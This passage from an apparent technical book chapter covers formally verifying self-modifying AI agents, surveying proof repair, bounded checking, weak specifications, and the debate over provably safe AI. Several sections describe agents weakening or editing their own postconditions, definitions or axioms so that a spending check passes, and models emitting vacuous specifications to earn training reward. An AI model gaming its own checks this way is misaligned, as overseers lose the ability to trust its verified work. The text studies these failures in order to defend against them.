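2. A round happens only if price ≤ left, so left − price is at least 0 afterwards.
3. When the loop ends, 0 ≤ left is still true, so the agent has spent no more than the limit.

Adapting an old proof like this is called proof repair. Talia Ringer's 2021 dissertation, *Proof Repair*, presents tools that automate it in Rocq for some changes to data types, including replacing a type with an equivalent one. A language model can attempt less regular repairs when given the old proof, the edit and the checker's error message. The agent that Li and colleagues evolved developed much the same method for its mathematical proofs.

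Proofs can also break for reasons unrelated to the logic. A verifier that relies on an SMT solver often stores no proof and runs the solver again after each edit. Renaming a variable or adding an irrelevant fact can change the solver's many arbitrary choices about what to try first, and a search that took a second may then run out of time. According to a presentation from the Lean project (2026), this was a serious problem with Z3, a solver that Lean's creator had developed earlier. Z3 caught thousands of defects at Microsoft, but its proofs for whole programs were too brittle to survive minor edits.

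Storing the proof avoids this as long as the formula stays the same, because a checker can follow the stored steps without searching. It requires disk space and a proof format that the checker and the solver both support, as with BCF and the solver cvc5.

When a repair attempt fails, it may be unclear whether the property has become false or the model just hasn't found the proof. A solver can sometimes show that the property is false by finding a counterexample, but sometimes neither a proof nor a counterexample turns up. The owner then needs a limit on how much to spend before rejecting the rewrite. In the example with 50 modules, a limit of 20 euros per failed attempt means two failures a day could cost up to 40 euros, more than half as much as all the successful proofs.

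A more dangerous kind of breakage produces no error message. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses a case in which Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had a model describe the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, in Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of bug fixes. This is an excellent way to find bugs, but the proofs are about the description, so if somebody edits the toolkit and not the description, every proof still passes. An acceptance check can rely on such proofs only if it generates the description from the code each time or, like L3M, runs the code that the theorems are about.

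### Cheaper evidence

Not every change justifies the effort of a proof. The simplest alternative is a type check, such as the one L3M uses to block a tool from accessing the network. The check covers every run, and repeating it after a rewrite takes only a moment of computing. The main drawback is that restricting tools this way reduced the share of tasks L3M finished.

Bounded checking covers every input but follows loops for only a fixed number of rounds. The checker writes out those rounds as one long formula and uses a solver to search for values that break the rule. Suppose the original purchasing loop runs on a computer whose numbers wrap round at 2³², with a limit of 2³² − 1 and a price of 2³¹. The first purchase is within the limit. On the second, `spent + price` wraps round to 0, so the test passes and the agent has committed 2³², one more than the limit. Checking just two rounds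 will find this fault because the solver's search covers every possible price, while random tests with everyday prices would almost certainly miss it. But a checker limited to ten rounds would miss a fault in a log that starts overwriting itself after a thousand entries.

Rust's standard library, which has about 34,000 functions and a new release every six weeks, gives an idea of how well this scales. Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* describes an effort by volunteers and companies to verify it, which began in November 2024. People wrote 725 harnesses for a bounded checker called Kani and more than 50 full proofs with another tool. Each harness is a small program that calls a function on arbitrary inputs. By October 2025, the growth in handwritten specifications had levelled off, with only a small part of the library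 covered.

A tool called Autoharness then generated 16,748 harnesses without any changes to the source code, and 11,970 of them passed. Each pass covers certain kinds of error, such as out-of-bounds array access or the use of uninitialized memory, but doesn't show that a function computes the right result. After a new release, the tool can generate the harnesses again, whereas people would have to revise handwritten ones.

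Property-based tests are useful for behaviour that types can't express and bounded checkers can't handle. The programmer states a general rule, and a program generates many inputs to look for an exception. For the date converter, the rule might be that converting a date to another format and back gives the same date. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues had an agent read the documentation of more than 100 popular Python packages, propose such rules and test them. One of the bugs it found was in NumPy, where a function that draws random numbers from an always-positive distribution sometimes returned negative ones.

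The agent produced 984 bug reports. Maaz and colleagues checked 50 of them by hand and found that 56% described real bugs. Among the reports that a model ranked highest, 86% did. Some false alarms came from rules that seemed obvious but were wrong. For example, the agent reported that a function for calculating Easter returned dates that weren't Sundays, but the maintainers replied that this was intended because the function also handles an older calendar.

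| Evidence | What it covers | What a rewrite requires |
|---|---|---|
| Type check | Every run, for properties that the types can express | Compile again |
| Property-based test | A sample of inputs, for any rule a program can test | Run again |
| Bounded check | Every input, up to a fixed number of loop rounds | Run again, perhaps with more rounds |
| Proof | Every run, for a property stated in logic | Reuse, repair or replace the proof |

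The last column matters most for a self-modifying agent. The first three methods don't depend on the code's internal logic, so rechecking a rewrite that keeps the same interface usually takes only computing time. A proof does depend on that logic, so it may need new ideas when the logic changes.

A rough calculation can help decide which evidence to require. Suppose tests leave a 5% chance of a harmful error in a rewritten module, and a proof would remove this risk for 2 euros. If a wrong date costs 10 euros to fix, a proof about the converter's results saves 50 cents on average and isn't worth buying. If an error in the spending counter could cost 1,000 euros, a proof saves up to 50 euros on average. The converter still needs a type check or a proof that it can't reach the counter, because otherwise its errors could cost just as much.

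Such estimates assume that errors are accidental, so they mean little if an attacker can choose the inputs. The decision also shouldn't depend on the agent's description of its change. It is safer to use a fixed rule based on which module changes and what that module can reach.

### What remains expensive

Cheaper proofs remove the obstacle that stopped most past projects. Jackson and Wing's case for lightweight methods rested partly on the price of proofs. If a model can write a proof for a few euros, an owner has less reason to settle for a bug-finder on important modules, and can afford to prove properties of code that will be obsolete within a day.

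Human work has not become cheaper to the same extent. In the example with 50 modules, two rewrites a day change a specification. If an expert who costs 100 euros an hour spends half an hour reading each new specification, the reading costs 100 euros a day, compared with 64 euros for the proofs. If proofs became ten times cheaper, the daily total would fall from 164 euros to about 106, and no further fall in their price could bring it below 100. Tolmach and Klaus also conclude that the bottleneck has moved to specifications and models.

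Leip distinguishes work that a project does once, such as the proof checker and the description of the processor, from work that recurs with each program. Each program needs its own statements about what is proved, but these are much shorter than the proofs. For Signal, though, the trusted text is still about 26,000 lines, three times as long as the C code of seL4. Rereading that much for each version would be hard for anyone, so an owner who wants frequent rewrites needs specifications that are short or seldom change.

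Some rewrites will fail however little effort proofs take, because they are unsafe or too complicated to prove safe. Plainer code can help. For example, the version of the purchasing loop that counts down subtracts only when `price ≤ left`, so its arithmetic never wraps round and its three-step proof also holds for the numbers the computer actually uses.

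## Specifications that are wrong, too weak or changed by the agent

A proof checker confirms that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification describes what the owner wants. A valid proof may therefore give no protection if the specification omits something important, if it is trivially true, or if the agent has edited it.

Take the omission first, and suppose that every new tool C for the example agent has to satisfy

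{0 ≤ spent ≤ limit} C {0 ≤ spent ≤ limit}

The date converter's line `spent := 0` meets this specification, since 0 ≤ 0 ≤ limit. The owner forgot to require that the total never falls. If s₀ is the value of `spent` before the tool runs, the corrected specification is

{spent = s₀ ∧ 0 ≤ s₀ ≤ limit} C {s₀ ≤ spent ≤ limit}

The converter now fails as soon as the agent has spent anything, because its proof would need s₀ ≤ 0.

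A trivial specification looks like this:

{spent > limit ∧ spent ≤ limit} C {spent ≤ limit}

No state satisfies the precondition, so the triple is true of every program, including one that spends without limit. A postcondition that is always true is equally useless. In a real specification the contradiction can be hard to see, because the conflicting conditions may be in different files.

For the edited specification, suppose the agent removes the test from its purchasing code and leaves only `spent := spent + price`. The verification condition becomes

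spent ≤ limit ⇒ spent + price ≤ limit,

which is false if the agent has spent 8 of 10 euros and the price is 4. If the agent can also change the postcondition to spent ≤ limit + price, the condition becomes

spent ≤ limit ⇒ spent + price ≤ limit + price.

This is true, so the checker accepts the rewrite, and the agent can spend 12 euros.

### Secrets in the choices left open

Chlipala, who proposed the self-improving compiler as a test problem, gives two warnings about omissions and illustrates both with an email server. The specification requires the server to list all of an employee's messages but allows any order, perhaps because the order on disk is the fastest. The server may then choose the order according to the boss's mail, so the employee could see the same messages in a different order when only the boss's inbox differs. Ten messages have about 3.6 million possible orders, so a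 single list can reveal almost 22 bits about the boss's inbox and still meet the specification.

Fixing the order would solve this for email. A compiler's output can't be fixed in the same way, because its specification has to allow many machine-code versions of the same source program so that people can invent new optimisations. If many users share one compiler, the version it produces for one user could reveal another user's code.

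Chlipala also warns about running time. The server may return the same list in the same order but take longer when the boss's inbox is full, and a specification of the output doesn't cover that. Adding the total time to the specification is still not enough, because the server could write to memory on a different schedule when the inbox is full, and a spy whose program runs on the same machine might notice.

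Chlipala's remedy is to let the system choose once, from a set of functions already known to be safe. Let p be what the employee may know and s everything secret. The loose specification is:

for every p and s, output(p, s) is in Allowed(p).

The stricter one is:

there is a function f in F such that, for every p and s, output(p, s) = f(p).

F might contain one function that sorts by date and another that sorts by sender. The server may use either, but its choice can't depend on s. Chlipala says the system then "gets to surprise us exactly once". To cover timing, f must also determine how long the answer takes. Chlipala has used a similar rule to prove that compilers don't introduce timing leaks.

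But an agent that rewrites itself can choose a new function with every rewrite. If it has read a password since its last choice, its choice among 16 safe functions can reveal 4 bits of the password, and later rewrites can reveal the rest. So the choice must not depend on secrets either. Someone also has to show that every function in F is safe, which is easy for sorting emails but much harder for most of what an agent does.

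### Specifications that language models write

If a language model writes the specification as well as the proof, the share of accepted proofs is a poor measure of success. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) collected 12,504 formal specifications, some of which models had translated from other languages, and asked models to write programs with proofs. At least one model succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 27% in Lean. The researchers inspected five random successes for each language and source. Of the specifications they inspected, about 9% were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. They also prevented models from altering the specification, so that a model could not replace a postcondition with `ensures true`, which is Dafny and Verus notation for a postcondition that is always true.

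In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) rebuilt an existing system in which a model writes Dafny code, and ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 on 164 short programming tasks. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those, 94.7% had no postcondition, so the proofs covered basics such as termination but not what the programs computed. The acceptance rate therefore doesn't measure how many programs were correct. The model was following the example in the system's prompt, which also had no postcondition.

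Requiring a postcondition helps, but the postcondition can still be too weak. Vempaty and colleagues built a system that accepts a program only if its postcondition refers to a definition in a separate specification. On two sets of Rust tasks, 11.5% and 14.8% of the accepted programs still failed hidden tests. Their example is a function that should return the largest number in a list. If the definition in the specification accepts any non-negative result, the function can return 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 and still have a valid proof.

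In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured the problem on a larger scale by running four systems with five models on 762 tasks. Verus accepted about half of the 13,716 results. Only 42.3% of the accepted results passed three further checks, which looked for trivial conditions, tried sample inputs and outputs, and compared each specification with a reference. More than half of those that failed a check did so only because Verus couldn't prove a match with the reference, so the failures aren't all wrong specifications. About 24% of the accepted results had either a concrete counterexample or a proof that the specification was trivial. The models included GPT-4o and others well behind today's best, so these rates may be out of date.

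Omissions were much more common than empty specifications. Only about 1.5% of the accepted results had a precondition equivalent to "false" or a postcondition equivalent to "true". In a typical omission, a function had to return the shortest list in a collection, but the specification required only that the result be as short as the shortest one. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], the function could return [9] and still meet the specification.

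Wang and colleagues also found probable defects in 36 of the 61 suspicious references they picked out for review. When they repaired one of these, 10 of the 11 results that had failed to match it were equivalent to the corrected version.

Training can push a model towards empty specifications, such as `ensures true` or `requires false`. *SpecRL* (2026) explains that an empty specification that verifies can earn a higher reward than an honest attempt that fails, so its training method gives empty ones no reward. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports a related trick in a task about the area of a farm. The specification contained a helper function that computed the answer, and the model's program just called it. An agent that writes its own specifications and needs valid proofs to get its rewrites accepted has the same incentive to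 write empty ones.

### Checking the specification itself

Tolmach and Klaus, of the verification company Runtime Verification, use a queue shared by several processes to illustrate why specifications are now the bottleneck. Before anyone can prove the queue correct, someone has to decide what "correct" means. It could mean that the queue never corrupts memory, or that items leave in the order they arrived. Someone also has to decide whether memory can run out and which steps another process can interrupt. A prover can start only after these choices are made, and if they are wrong, even a valid proof establishes the wrong property.

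FaithformBench, a benchmark by Cornish and colleagues, includes an example of a hidden contradiction. A model had to translate into Lean the deliberately false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The model declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so Lean can prove the false conclusion from an impossible assumption. Cornish and colleagues found such silent changes in every specially trained translation model they tested, most often in the models that were best at translating correct statements.

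A specification can also pass every check but describe a different program from the one it was written for. Tolmach and Klaus cite a test in which Claude had to specify how the database Etcd implements Raft, a method for several computers to agree on a shared record. Claude essentially reproduced the specification from the original Raft paper, which had little to do with Etcd's code. The specifications that leading models wrote in that test scored almost 100% for syntax but only about 46% for matching the real system.

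Some of the checking can be automated. *P³* (2026) describes a method that alters the outputs in correct input-output pairs and checks that the specification rejects the altered versions. For the first specification in this section, lowering `spent` from 4 to 0 would have exposed the missing requirement. A language model also checks whether each specification is a tautology or is unrelated to the code. Sample cases still miss some faults. When Wang and colleagues deliberately weakened 415 postconditions, their samples exposed 334 of them.

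Another approach is to write one specification for a whole class of tasks. In Theorem Labs' *lf-lean*, models translated 1,276 statements from a Rocq textbook into Lean. For each statement, a program generated the theorem that a correct translation has to satisfy, so people had to review only the generator. The models translated 97% of the statements unaided. People then spent about 15 hours solving six hard cases, after which the models translated the rest.

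Theorem Labs counts a translation as correct only if the two statements are equivalent and their parts correspond. Equivalence alone is too weak, because under the usual definition all true statements are equivalent. If a C++ compiler is correct, for example, the word "True" would be a valid translation of "my C++ compiler is correct".

When an agent makes a rewrite that should preserve behaviour, such as a faster file tool, the specification could always be that the new version does what the old one did. This would also preserve the old version's faults, and it would not help with a new feature.

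### Who may edit the theorem

An agent can edit the source code of L3M, the agent runtime written in Lean. L3M's theorems stop a rewrite that breaks them, but not one that also edits the theorems. Eisenach and colleagues warn that an agent trying to raise a score or get a successful build could also alter the evaluator, or add an assumption that makes the proof easy. The agent needn't intend any harm, since while fixing errors it may treat a theorem that no longer holds as another error to correct.

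Their remedy is to give the specification and the evaluation criteria to someone other than the agent, under a separate grant, and to judge every rewrite against them. The example agent's owner could keep the theorem, the definitions it uses, the evaluator and a list of permitted axioms where the agent can't change them. A fixed program, like the trusted runtime of Li and colleagues, would check the agent's proof against the owner's copy of the theorem and reject any proof that uses an unlisted axiom.

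The definitions need the same protection as the theorem. Otherwise the agent could leave "spent ≤ limit" unchanged and redefine `spent` as the money spent since the last restart. The list of axioms matters because an extra axiom such as price = 0 would let the purchasing code pass verification without its test. If the agent's task is to specify existing code, the code needs protection too. *Spec-Harness* (2026) warns that current methods don't check whether a model has quietly changed a program to fit the specification it wrote.

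The arrangement causes delay and extra work when a specification has to change for a good reason. Suppose a seller begins to give refunds. The counter should now be able to lower `spent`, but the corrected specification requires s₀ ≤ spent, so the checker rejects a rewrite that the owner would want. The agent has to ask for a new specification and wait for someone to read it. L3M has a strict rule of this kind for Makefiles, which contain the commands for building a program. A human approves the exact contents of the file, and any later edit cancels the approval, even if it only corrects a comment. If such requests come often, people may start approving them without reading them, as they seem to do with Claude Code's permission prompts.

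An automatic check can reduce the number of requests. If the agent proposes to replace the precondition P and postcondition Q with P′ and Q′, the owner's program can try to prove the two implications that keep callers' proofs valid:

P ⇒ P′ and Q′ ⇒ Q.

If both implications hold, nobody has to review the new specification. A contradictory precondition fails the first implication unless the old precondition was also contradictory. The postconditions "true" and spent ≤ limit + price each fail the second. A specification that allows refunds also fails, and it should go to the owner because someone has to decide how the counter can distinguish real refunds from fake ones.

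### The dispute over provably safe AI

In their 2023 paper *Provably Safe Systems*, the physicists and AI researchers Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that AI systems should have to prove that their actions comply with formal safety rules, and that secure hardware should block any action without such a proof. The Decoder's *In their quest for AGI safety, researchers are turning to mathematical proof* describes their example of terrorists who use AI to design a virus and drones to spread it. Computer chips would not run the unsafe design program, the DNA synthesiser would not make the virus, and the drones would not fly. Another device would control changes to the rules. Tegmark and Omohundro left open how to state "don't let humanity go extinct" formally, and suggested starting with simpler problems, such as those in cybersecurity.

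*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, developed this into a framework with three parts. A world model describes the effects the AI system's outputs may have, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks the outputs against both.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used a formal tool to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the check didn't cover a faulty transistor or the landing itself. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions. Dickson also argues that the most serious threats from AI are the hardest to describe formally. Proving a DNA sequence harmless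 would require defining harm and predicting the sequence's effects on a human body. In 2022, an advanced simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Misinformation is hard even to define, since a genuine photograph can mislead people out of context.

Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes a similar point about biology, which would need roughly a thousand years of progress. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

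*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) argues that a model can support a guarantee without being exact. If a temperature always stays below 50 degrees, a proof can use that fact without predicting the temperature at any moment. The proofs about the example agent's harness rely on the same idea, since they allow for every text the language model could produce. They work because the harness can refuse a bad request. It's much harder to find a useful limit on how people might react to what an AI system tells them, and one commenter on Ammann's post asked how it could be done. A model that allows every possible reaction would be correct, but nobody could use it to prove that any message is safe.

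In the same discussion, Omohundro answered the objection about DNA by saying that a biosafety board would list permitted sequences and a gatekeeper would prevent the machine from making anything else. The proposal did not involve computing which sequences are harmless. Hatfield-Dodds was unconvinced and called it "risible" to claim that anyone could specify and verify safety properties that matter. Hatfield-Dodds thought the approach suited closed, well-understood domains, while its advocates justified its importance by pointing to general AI systems, and wanted to see a working demonstration. A defender replied that the framework was less than a year old and that several funded projects would test it.

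Omohundro expected AI to make verified software widely available, and the proofs that Claude and AlphaProof Code produced in 2026 are good evidence that this is happening. But those proofs are about programs running on formally described processors. They don't answer Dickson's objection, because none of them required a definition of harm to a person.

Omohundro's list avoids the need for such a definition inside the machine, where the rule is that every sequence it makes must be on the list. The board still has to judge which sequences are harmless, and no proof covers that judgement. The gatekeeper would also reject every harmless sequence that nobody has listed yet, so researchers who work with new sequences would have to keep asking for additions. Each addition would change the specification and could introduce an error.
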